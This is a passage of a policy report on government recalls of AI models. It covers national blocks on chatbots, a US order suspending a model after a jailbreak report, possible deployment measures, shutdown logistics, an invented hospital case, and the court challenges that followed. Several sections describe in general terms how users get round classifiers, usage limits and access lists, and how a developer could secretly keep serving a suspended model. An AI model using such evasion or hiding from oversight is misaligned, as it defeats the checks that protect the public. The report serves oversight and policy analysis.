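| Italy, DeepSeek (January 2025) | GDPR | Inadequate answers about personal data | Processing of Italian users' data | No end date in the order | None announced with the order |
| South Korea, DeepSeek (February 2025) | Personal Information Protection Act, through a recommendation | Data sent to other companies; gaps in the privacy policy | New app downloads | 72 | Revised privacy policy and changes to data handling |
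| Indonesia, Grok (January 2026) | Rules on online platforms | Sexual deepfakes without consent | Access from Indonesia | 22 | Written commitments from X, with continued monitoring |
| Malaysia, Grok (January 2026) | Communications and Multimedia Act | Sexual deepfakes without consent | Access from Malaysia | 12 | New safeguards, with continued monitoring |

All five were restrictions, because people in other countries kept the service. Still, the Italian order against ChatGPT led OpenAI to block Italian users, much as the June order later led Anthropic to block everyone. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, told OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It did not order the company to turn off ChatGPT, but OpenAI could not run the service there without processing that data.

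Unlike Commerce in June, the Garante then published a list of conditions with dates. It did so on 11 April 2023, less than two weeks after the block began. OpenAI had until 30 April to meet the main conditions, and it restored the service on 28 April. The Garante gave it until the end of September to introduce a full age-verification system, so users did not have to wait for that system before the service returned. OpenAI knew what it had to do, and outsiders could check whether it had done it.

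The same regulator had much less success with DeepSeek. The Chinese company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. But a company that does not want the Italian market, or denies being in it, has little reason to negotiate a return. The order also could not stop people in Italy from running DeepSeek's open-weight models on their own computers, though this matters less to a privacy regulator because those users send no data to China.

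A milder measure was effective in South Korea. DeepSeek suspended new downloads on 15 February 2025 on the advice of the privacy regulator, while people who already had the app could keep using it. The regulator found that the company had sent user data to firms in China and the United States without consent, and that one Beijing firm had also received users' prompts. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after 72 days, compared with Italy's 28. Because existing users kept their access, the difference in length is a poor guide to which regulator did more harm.

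In January 2026 Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexual images of real women and children. X, the social network that carries Grok, announced in mid-January that it would no longer let users edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February. Both countries had leverage, as did regulators in Europe and elsewhere, who were pressing X at the same time. Help Net Security reports that the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X over Grok in January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

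Since 2 December 2026, the EU has had a more direct rule against the same abuse, a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement.

### China and the United Kingdom

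China's main rules on generative AI date from August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report the matter to the authorities. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious, officials can order it to suspend the service. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can tell other bodies to take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking the service.

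Chinese officials can suspend a service for breaking the content rules, without finding a catastrophic risk. They also have earlier control over services that could influence public opinion, which must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The suspension power does not cover a service that a Chinese company offers only abroad, though the government has other ways to put pressure on a company in its territory.

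The United Kingdom has strong testers but no statute written for recalling a frontier model. Its AI Security Institute broke through Fable 5's safeguards within hours, but it works with developers by agreement and cannot give them orders. British regulators have to use narrower powers. The privacy regulator can stop a company from processing personal data, much as Italy did. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court to make internet providers or app stores cut off a service that breaks online safety law, but that law concerns harmful content and does not cover everything a chatbot does.

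If an event threatened serious damage and existing law was not enough, ministers could also make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which can prohibit specified activities. The regulations lapse within seven days of going before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Ministers could use this power against a model that was helping attackers to shut down hospitals, but probably not in response to a report that a model might do so.

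### Switching off at the source and blocking at the border

In June, Commerce was able to have Fable 5 switched off at its source because Anthropic was under its jurisdiction. It did not have to find the model's users or persuade internet providers to block them. Other governments can ask the developer to exclude their residents, or require internet providers and app stores to block access. Users can often get around such a block with a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

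For most frontier models, the Commission depends on a foreign developer to carry out a recall. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it demand that an American developer withdraw a model from the EU, but does not let it cut off the servers. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it. The Act concerns the European market, so even a recall aimed at a French company such as Mistral would not clearly stop sales in Brazil. French officials might be able to do more, because the company is on their territory.

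Whether a border block is enough depends on who is harmed. Italy could protect Italians' data by stopping an app from collecting it. But if a model helps criminals break into computers, a criminal in Ohio can still use it against a hospital in Lyon after every European has lost access. The hospital may also lose a tool for finding its own security weaknesses, so the block could leave Europe worse off unless it leads the developer to repair the model everywhere.

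Such persuasion can work, as the pressure on X suggests, but only on a company that wants access to the European market. It would work best on a developer with many European customers and worst on one in DeepSeek's position in Italy. To deal with a serious cyber danger, the Commission would therefore need the cooperation of the developer or of the government where the model runs. That dependence also explains why foreign customers worry about American supply, since the US government can cut off access to a model that EU regulators have found safe.

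## Choosing a measure and carrying it out

Officials who have evidence of a danger and a legal power to act still have to decide what to order, and a shutdown is only one option. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) listed options for developers, not governments, and later work has built on their list. They sorted the measures into five groups: limits on who can use a model, on how often they can use it, on what it can do and on what people may use it for, and shutdown. They wanted a range of options because a company will hesitate to shut down a model that its customers depend on, but may take a milder step early.

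*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) combines their list with constant logging and with thresholds for using each measure. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) used documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to assess how practical twenty controls are. Fifteen rely on technology that a major provider already uses commercially. Ansari considers thirteen of the twenty adequate against a user with few resources, but only three adequate against one with the resources of an intelligence service. These ratings are one researcher's judgments. A second rater checked seven of the readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five.

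The table applies the idea to a government order against a hosted model. The times are rough estimates.

| Measure | Danger it suits | Time needed | Who is harmed | How people evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter classifier | A known jailbreak or type of request | Hours for a crude filter, weeks for an accurate one | Users with harmless requests that look suspicious | Rewording a request or splitting it up |
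| Removal of one capability or tool | Harm that depends on it, such as an agent acting on other computers | Hours | Customers whose products need it | Connecting the model's answers to their own tools |
| Usage limits | Harm that takes volume, such as mass fraud or distillation | Minutes to hours | Heavy users, including businesses | Spreading requests over many accounts |
| Vetted users only | Misuse by strangers when safeguards are weak | Hours with a list ready, weeks without one | Everyone off the list, especially small firms | Stealing or borrowing an approved account |
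| Limits by country or nationality | Use by foreign states | Hours by country, weeks or more by nationality | Allies, customers abroad and foreign staff | Virtual private networks, false papers or a local helper |
| Suspension for all | Severe danger that nobody can isolate | Hours | Every user | Switching to a similar model |
| Ban on the developer's internal use | Insider misuse, or a model that itself acts dangerously | Hours to order, much longer to verify | The developer's research, including repairs | Running a copy that outsiders don't know about |

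Removing a capability can be very precise. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people after problems with the results. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives this as an example of a company responding to a minor incident. Tools are harder to remove when they run on the customer's computers. According to Ansari, OpenAI offers its own isolated environment for an agent's tools, while the other three vendors mostly leave customers to build one. A developer can stop its model from issuing commands to tools on a customer's computers, but the customer can still copy commands from the model's text answers.

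Usage limits don't prevent harm that requires only one answer from the model, such as a recipe for a poison. They work better against the misuse of agents. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a developer raises its hourly limit on prompts, and people use the model to run large numbers of agents for political subversion and industrial espionage. The developer then restores the limit for everyone except approved customers in fields such as energy and emergency services.

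A list of approved users can also fail, because attackers may take over the accounts of trustworthy users. In another of their cases, attackers use a leaked model to get past a stronger model's filters. The developer considers keeping the stronger model available to approved customers, but decides that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it shuts the model down for everyone.

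A ban on internal use would make sense if the model itself had started to act outside its instructions. It doesn't suit a jailbreak, because a developer's staff can often use the model without its public safeguards anyway. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that if a model causes losses while its abilities exceed its safeguards, the operator should halt it, audit everything it did and restart it only after testing the safeguards. A government would struggle to confirm that the halt was complete, since the developer controls the servers and the records.

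### Why the June order switched off everything

Commerce chose a nationality-based limit for a service with hundreds of millions of users. It also gave Anthropic very little time, though accounts differ on what the reported 90-minute deadline was for. The Anthropic source who spoke to Axios said the deadline was given in the 1 p.m. phone call, so it would have expired at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the letter arrived. HSF Kramer describes it as the time allowed for complying with the order, in which case it would have expired at 6:51 p.m.

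Axios's version is more likely, because it is more detailed and because Anthropic says the order took effect immediately. However, the claim of a deadline comes from Anthropic's side. In both versions, some users could access Fable 5 until almost 10 p.m.

Even a deadline of several days would probably not have let Anthropic keep the service available to Americans. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not the user's nationality. Checking passports would not have been enough either, because export law treats lawful permanent residents of the United States like citizens. Anthropic would have had to accept an Indian citizen with a green card and reject an Indian colleague on a work visa. Many requests also come from a company's software, with no sign of which employee started them.

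Suppose Anthropic had bought an identity check that wrongly admitted only one foreign applicant in a thousand. If 100 million foreign users had applied, it would have admitted 100,000 of them, and each could have counted as an unlicensed export. A company facing criminal penalties has good reason not to rely on such a check.

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so screening out foreign customers would not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to keep some of its own engineers away from a model they helped build and maintain. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues for vetting employees in sensitive roles instead. A week before the order, a presidential memorandum had told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies, and listed help with vetting staff as one form of assistance.

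In the exemption of 26 June, Lutnick listed organisations and let their foreign employees use Mythos 5 as well, so nobody had to check each person's nationality. He could have done the same on 12 June, at least for the Glasswing partners, whom Anthropic had already selected.

A future order restricting access by nationality might not cause a total shutdown. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with such orders. But checking nationality would require millions of people to hand over identity documents to use a chatbot, and a foreign spy could still get access through an American.

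### A narrower measure for Fable 5

A US official told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that patching the jailbreak in Fable 5 could resolve the standoff. Security experts told the Financial Times that such a patch would take weeks and that new jailbreaks might appear afterwards. Anthropic therefore could not have made a precise repair on the afternoon of 12 June, so the choice between fixing the model and withdrawing it was in practice a demand to withdraw it.

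The repair was ready 18 days later. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Attackers can try more than once, however. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If Anthropic closed an account after ten blocked attempts, the chance would fall to about 10% per account. Anthropic adds that the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, but the example still shows why a developer would combine a classifier with usage limits.

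Anthropic could have used a cruder filter while it trained the accurate one. Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could have sent every request containing computer code there for a few weeks. Recognising code is easier than judging whether a request about code is dangerous. Programmers would have lost Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 in their work, but translators, lawyers and hospital staff would have kept the model. Some attackers would have evaded the filter by describing code in ordinary words. Press accounts of the calls that day do not mention either side suggesting anything like this.

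Anthropic could also have searched its records for people who had used the jailbreak. It keeps Fable 5 prompts for 30 days and had released the model only three days before the order, so it should still have had all of them. According to Nolan, Semafor reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had used Amazon's technique, and a search would have been the natural response. Anthropic already prohibited use from China, so such a group must have got round one geographic restriction. Closing the group's accounts and blocking the technique would have been a more direct response than another limit based on where people come from.

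The crude filter and the search would together have met the concern officials stated in public. But an official who thought any filter on Fable 5 would soon fail would have needed to suspend the model for everyone, including Americans, while government testers tried the harder attacks. A suspension of a few days for this testing would have been easier to defend than an open-ended order based on nationality.

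### Carrying out a shutdown

The first practical problem for a developer ordered to suspend a hosted model is finding every route through which people can use it. In June the routes included cloud companies and the products of firms such as GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and write code. On 12 June, GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, which it offers in ten places, including its website and phone app (GitHub, 2026). All other Claude models in Copilot stayed available.

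A developer can prepare for this by keeping a register of everyone who hosts or resells its model, including a contact for each who can be reached at night. For large training runs, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends a direct line to the cloud operator so that the operator can shut down the hardware at once. The same arrangement would work for a model in public use. An official drafting an order should name the resellers too, or at least state whether they must act on the developer's request.

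Agents need more care than chatbots because they may be halfway through a job. An agent that is moving customer records might have copied some to the new database and deleted others from the old one when its model is withdrawn. According to *SoK* (2026), the standard response to a compromised agent is to revoke its passwords and access keys, block its outgoing connections, freeze its task queue and save its logs. In a recall the agent is usually still working properly, so the operator should let it finish the current step first if there is time. The operator also has to stop the agent from switching automatically to another model, which would inherit the same permissions and might misunderstand a half-finished job.

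An older model is the obvious replacement, but customers need to test it because instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another. In its guide to the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig also advised companies to check customer contracts, data rules and industry regulations before switching. Ordinary retirements leave time for these checks. On 3 September, GitHub (2026) announced that it would remove four models on 2 October and named a substitute for each. It also warned that a customer's administrator might have to enable the substitute. That administrator may be unavailable during a sudden recall, so companies should enable their fallback in advance.

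O'Brien and colleagues recommend that the developer warn safety-critical customers first, having agreed on a fallback with them beforehand. An email and a public notice may be enough for individual subscribers. They also suggest writing the possibility of a shutdown into contracts and exempting it from any guarantee of uninterrupted service. Otherwise a developer might hurry a dangerous model back online to avoid paying compensation.

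Someone then has to confirm that access has ended. Willison's script, which sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute, is a good basic method. A developer could run similar scripts through each cloud company, region and model name, and record the time of the last successful answer on each route. The developer should also check billing data for customers who are still getting answers. Customers need their own record of when they lost access and what they used instead, in case a regulator asks.

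These checks depend on the developer's honesty. A company could keep serving the model to selected customers under another name, and an outside tester might not notice. Secure hardware could in principle prove which model produced an answer, but according to Ansari, providers don't yet offer that proof to people who use a model over the internet. An official who distrusts the developer would need to inspect the servers.

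Companies have had little practice carrying out these measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy from the chipmaker NVIDIA that provides for safety drills and for rolling a model back to an earlier version. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still lists tested instructions for revoking access or rolling back a model as something the field needs to develop. Bills that would require developers to be able to shut a model down would achieve more if they also required drills.

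### What a recall cannot reach

O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their framework because nobody can enforce most of its measures on them. A user who runs the weights privately can ignore a usage limit, remove a separate classifier, and undo safeguards trained into the model by training it further. Governments can still ask cloud companies and online marketplaces to stop offering the model. That would affect many people who don't have powerful computers, but not a well-funded attacker.

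A hosted model can end up in the same position if someone steals its weights. A recall would then cut off legitimate customers but not the thief, because the developer can shut down only its own service. The recall would help only if there were still reason to fear misuse of that service.

Even when every copy of a model is under control, a recall achieves less if other models have similar abilities. In Anthropic's tests, other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5, but the June order did not cover them. American programmers could use a Kimi model without going to a Chinese website. GitHub's September notice lists Kimi K2.7 Code among the models in Copilot and recommends its successor, Kimi K3, as the replacement.

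If Anthropic's tests are right, the recall took away none of the help that the report demonstrated. It could still have prevented harm from harder tasks that only a Mythos-class model could do, until another developer released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. If officials expected that in six months, they could use the time to repair important software, but defenders would need access to the best models during those months. Toner told the Financial Times that the export controls kept the models from allies just when those allies were supposed to be using them for cyber defence.

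### A hospital supplier on a Friday evening

Nolan reported that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals in the United Kingdom had been using Fable 5 before the shutdown. Carns did not say what they used it for. The following invented case shows what a customer would have to do.

A company supplies software to 40 hospitals. The software uses a hosted frontier model to draft discharge summaries, sort patients' messages by urgency and suggest billing codes. An agent also compares patients' medication lists overnight and flags differences for a pharmacist. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, every request to the model starts to fail.

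At 6:05 p.m., an engineer sends a test prompt to an older model from the same developer and gets a response, so the network and the company's account are working and only the newer model is unavailable. The developer states on its website that a government order has suspended the newer model, and gives no return date.

**6:15 p.m.** The engineer freezes the agent's queue, which the software was about to continue processing with the older model. Nobody has tested that model on medication lists. The agent has checked 310 of 500 patients, so the company sends the other 190 names to the hospitals' pharmacists.

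**6:25 p.m.** Staff start phoning the hospitals about the patient messages, since a delay could hurt someone. The hospitals expect 2,000 messages overnight, of which about 100 will be urgent. In a test that spring, the newer model missed 1% of urgent messages and the older one missed 4%. Switching to the older model would mean missing about four urgent messages instead of one, so the company asks nurses to read all 2,000. At one minute per message, this takes about 50 minutes of work at each hospital.

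**7:30 p.m.** The company moves discharge summaries to the older model. It did well in the spring test, and a doctor checks every draft before a patient receives it. Billing can wait until Monday.

**8:30 p.m.** A search of the software finds two more connections to the suspended model. One is in a test system that reaches it through a cloud reseller. The other uses a model name that always points to the developer's newest release. The engineer disables both and records the times.

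Over the weekend the company's lawyer checks whether the hospitals' contracts allow the older model. On Monday the company starts testing a model from a second developer, in case the government extends the order to the first developer's other products. It compares the new model's sorting of messages with the nurses' decisions for a week before relying on it. *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, by the law firm Steptoe, draws the same lesson from the Fable 5 case, that nothing critical should depend on a single model.

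The backup would also be useful during an outage unrelated to a government order. On 16 July, two weeks after Fable 5 returned, a fault at the model's provider caused errors in Copilot for four and a half hours. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) notes that users could avoid the problem by choosing another model.

The hospitals got through the weekend because the supplier had tested the older model in the spring. Without that test, doctors would have had to write every discharge summary themselves. Officials could also have helped by letting listed hospitals keep the model for a week. Discharge summaries pose little cyber risk, and the developer could have blocked any request from those accounts that contained code.

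When the suspended model comes back, the supplier should repeat its spring test on the restored model before switching to it again. The developer may have added a classifier that misclassifies a question about an infection as a dangerous biology request and passes it to the older model. The nurses keep reading the messages until the restored model passes the test.

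## How an order ends: court challenge and negotiated return

A customer like the hospital supplier can prepare for a recall but can do little to end one. An order ends when a court sets it aside or the government withdraws it. Commerce withdrew the June order after 18 days, before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

### What a judge may review

Most lawsuits against federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's authority or skips a required procedure. Congress exempted actions under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) from most of the APA, including its rules on public notice, hearings and judicial review (50 U.S.C. § 4821).

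The exemption has a reasonable purpose. Officials may have to stop a shipment of chips before a public comment period could end, and they may be acting on intelligence they can't reveal. But in an ordinary APA case, the agency must give the judge the documents it relied on and can't defend itself with reasons it thought of later. Anyone suing over the June order couldn't have used that process to find out what Commerce knew about the jailbreak.

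A company can also appeal inside the department. BIS's rules give it 45 days to ask the Under Secretary to reconsider, but the decision stays in force unless he suspends it. In June the Under Secretary was Kessler, the head of BIS. His superior, Lutnick, had signed the order, so an appeal was unlikely to succeed.

Judges can still hear claims that an export order violates the Constitution or goes beyond the statute. The federal appeals court in San Francisco said so in *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a case about an earlier export law with a similar exemption.

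It is hard to win by arguing that an order exceeds the statute. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football. The challenger usually has to show that the agency did something a statute specifically forbids, and a better reading of an unclear provision is not enough. No statute specifically forbids Commerce to treat the use of a hosted model as an export. The protection for informational materials comes closest, but it limits only one of the two provisions Lutnick cited. The June order could therefore have exceeded the law and still survived in court.

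A due process claim might have a better chance. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take away liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice and a chance to respond first. In an emergency, officials may act first and hold the hearing afterwards. Anthropic says it received 90 minutes' notice by phone and no details of the threat. The government could answer that the danger was urgent, and that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. The second argument is weaker for Anthropic's American sales, which the order also stopped in practice.

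Anthropic or a user could also argue that a model's answers are speech. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein made a similar argument when he sued over export controls on encryption software in 1995, and he won before an appeals panel in 1999. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules soon afterwards. Bernstein's argument relied on programmers reading source code to exchange ideas. Nobody reads a model's weights that way, so a challenger would do better to base the claim on the model's answers.

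Alternatively, Anthropic could have claimed that the order punished it for criticising the government. Just Security noted in June that some people already suspected this because of the company's quarrel with the Pentagon. But the Amazon report gave officials a separate reason to act, and Sacks denied any connection.

#### Who may sue

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs a concrete injury that the order caused and that a ruling could remedy. Anthropic clearly qualified. If an American customer had sued, the government could have argued that the order left Americans free to use Fable 5 and that Anthropic chose to cut them off. The customer could have replied that Anthropic had no other practical way to comply, and that reply would probably have succeeded.

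A hospital in Lyon could argue only that the order exceeded the statute, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution.

### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic did not sue over the June order, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, filed a complaint in federal court in Washington on 23 June, 11 days after the order. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and said it would seek an injunction to block enforcement in the meantime.

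Legion was well placed to sue because some of its software developers were Canadians working from Canada. The order barred them directly, so the government could not blame their loss of access on Anthropic's decision to shut everyone out.

Legion argued that the order exceeded both ECRA and IEEPA, the sanctions law. It also claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to the complaint quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick is not known to have relied on IEEPA, and Legion probably cited it because ECRA borrows IEEPA's protection for informational materials. The contract could have helped with a due process claim by giving Legion something to call property.

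Legion described its harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential". It said it had lost "the latest tool at the centre of its development", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), and could never regain the ground it lost to competitors. A judge would probably have doubted that the harm was existential, because Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days before the order, Legion could still use Opus 4.8, and its competitors had lost Fable 5 too. Legion had a stronger case that even a modest loss was irreparable, because companies can rarely recover damages from the federal government for this kind of harm.

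Even if Legion had won, the court might have restored the model only to Legion. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that federal judges probably cannot block a policy for people who are not parties to the case. The justices left open whether the APA lets a judge cancel an agency's decision for everyone, but the export exemption would have made it hard for Legion to seek that remedy.

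Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. With the controls gone, there was no order left to vacate, and federal courts generally do not decide disputes that have ended. A court can continue, however, if the government stopped voluntarily and might do the same thing again, or if such disputes always end before a court can rule. Legion could have argued that Commerce had not given up the power it claimed, but it would have had to pay for a long case about a model it could already use again.

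Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers at Spencer Fane, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). "Without evidence" goes too far, because officials had the Amazon report, though they never published it. Her complaint about process is harder to answer, and no court considered it.

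### Anthropic's case against the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives a better idea of how judges treat sudden action against an AI developer. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. When Anthropic refused, he designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and the company challenged each designation in a different court.

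| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Anthropic sued | 9 March | 9 March |
| Decision on emergency relief | 26 March, for Anthropic (17 days) | 8 April, against Anthropic (30 days) |
| Main ruling | 27 August, mostly for Anthropic (171 days) | 25 September, against Anthropic (200 days) |

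#### The California ruling

In March, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction against both the designation and Trump's instruction to federal agencies to stop using Claude. She put the injunction on hold for seven days so the government could appeal. If the Pentagon was worried about the chain of command, she wrote, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026).

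Lin reached the same view in her final ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a hearing before acting. She also found that the designation violated the statute it was issued under and the Administrative Procedure Act.

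The government's documents were important to the result. Its entire rationale was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three measures it was supposed to justify. Officials also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

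In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon could do so, but it does not explain why defence contractors had to stop all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military.

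#### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, made under section 4713, by two votes to one. That section covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system, while the statute in the California case requires a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that its motive does not matter. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the California case.

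Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", like the words around it, should cover only deceptive or subversive conduct. Otherwise, she argued, the government could designate any contractor that enforces a contract term the government dislikes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that a software provider could now count as a risk simply because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Developers of hosted models need the same kind of ability to carry out a recall, so meeting one department's requirement could count against them with another.

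The different wording can explain why the courts disagreed about the designations, but they also disagreed about the Constitution. Lin found no urgency that excused skipping a hearing, whereas the D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon needed to act quickly and could offer a hearing afterwards. Lin also found retaliation for speech, but the D.C. Circuit attributed the government's actions to the contract dispute, noting that the Pentagon had kept pursuing a deal after Anthropic published its views on AI safety. That reasoning is strong for the end of the contract but less convincing for the wider ban on contractors that Lin also reviewed.

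#### Where the cases stand

*Judge* (Huamani, 2026) reported on 28 August that the government would probably fight Lin's ruling, but it is unclear whether the government has appealed. In Washington, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

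By 20 November the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to do so because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. However, three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work.

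#### What the rulings mean for a recall

Anthropic would have struggled to repeat its California victory in a challenge to the June order. The export exemption would have ruled out its claims under the Administrative Procedure Act. It lost a separate claim that the government had exceeded its constitutional powers, though that claim concerned different actions. Retaliation would also have been harder to prove, because officials had a technical report in June, whereas in February Trump had publicly called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company".

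That leaves due process as Anthropic's most promising claim. The government could argue that a jailbreak in a product with hundreds of millions of users was more urgent than a contract dispute. But the D.C. Circuit only excused the government from holding a hearing *before* it acted. If a suspension had lasted for months, Anthropic could still have argued that it was owed a prompt hearing afterwards.

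### Could a court have acted in 18 days?

If Anthropic had sued on 12 June and the court had moved as fast as Lin did in March, Anthropic would have won an injunction on 29 June, one day before Commerce lifted the controls. With the same seven-day hold, the injunction would have taken effect on 6 July, five days after Fable 5 returned. Legion sued later and, at the same pace, would have waited until 10 July for a decision. A final ruling in either case would have taken until about December.

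A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days, sometimes hours. But in June, the judge would have had to overrule a warning of immediate danger before seeing much of the evidence. The D.C. Circuit's refusal of emergency relief in April shows how the judge might have ruled. The judges in that case weighed the Pentagon's wartime needs against what their order called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In June, a judge would also have had to consider the customers who had lost the model, including hospitals and cyber defenders.

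The government can therefore suspend a model for two or three weeks with little risk that a court will stop it. If it then withdraws the order, the case usually ends without a ruling, and the next developer has no precedent to rely on. This can happen even if officials don't plan it. Litigation is more useful against a suspension that lasts for months, and the prospect of a lawsuit may encourage the government to settle sooner.

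### The negotiated return

Anthropic probably expected talks to be faster than a lawsuit. It had filed confidentially for a stock market listing weeks earlier, so it also had reason to avoid another public fight. Wingrove and Metz report that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction. Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns.

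The Pentagon lawsuits evidently didn't prevent an agreement with Commerce. Asked about Legion's suit, Anthropic said only that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter.

#### The two letters

In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Anthropic described them as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5 or, as far as reporters could tell, explain what Anthropic had done to earn the exemption. Because he had the right to change the list of partners at any time, they had little reason to rebuild important work around Mythos 5.

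Commerce did not publish the BIS evaluation that Lutnick cited when he lifted the controls four days later. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to give more of its American and international partners access to Mythos 5. It may have done so willingly, but the government kept some influence over who could use the model after the formal order ended.

#### The new classifier

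Anthropic says that its new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests. It doesn't say what share of harmless requests the classifier blocks, which matters because they are far more common. Suppose that 100 out of every million coding requests use the technique, and that the classifier blocks 99% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would stop 99 uses of the technique and about 10,000 harmless requests, so about 99% of the blocked requests would be harmless.

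The 99% figure also covers only one technique. An attacker who knows that Anthropic has blocked it will try another, and the figure does not measure how well the safeguards would work against that one.

#### Four commitments

When it announced Fable 5's return, Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- **Access before release.** For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, government partners will get expanded early access to test both the model and its safeguards. Anthropic staff will work with them.
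- **Information about safeguards.** The company will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, tell officials about them and share its repairs for independent testing. Officials will also see its reports on security threats before publication.
- **Joint research.** Anthropic will create teams for shared priorities and provide a "significant" amount of computing power for government tests and research.
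- **A common standard.** It will work with the government and other developers on voluntary security and evaluation standards for the industry.

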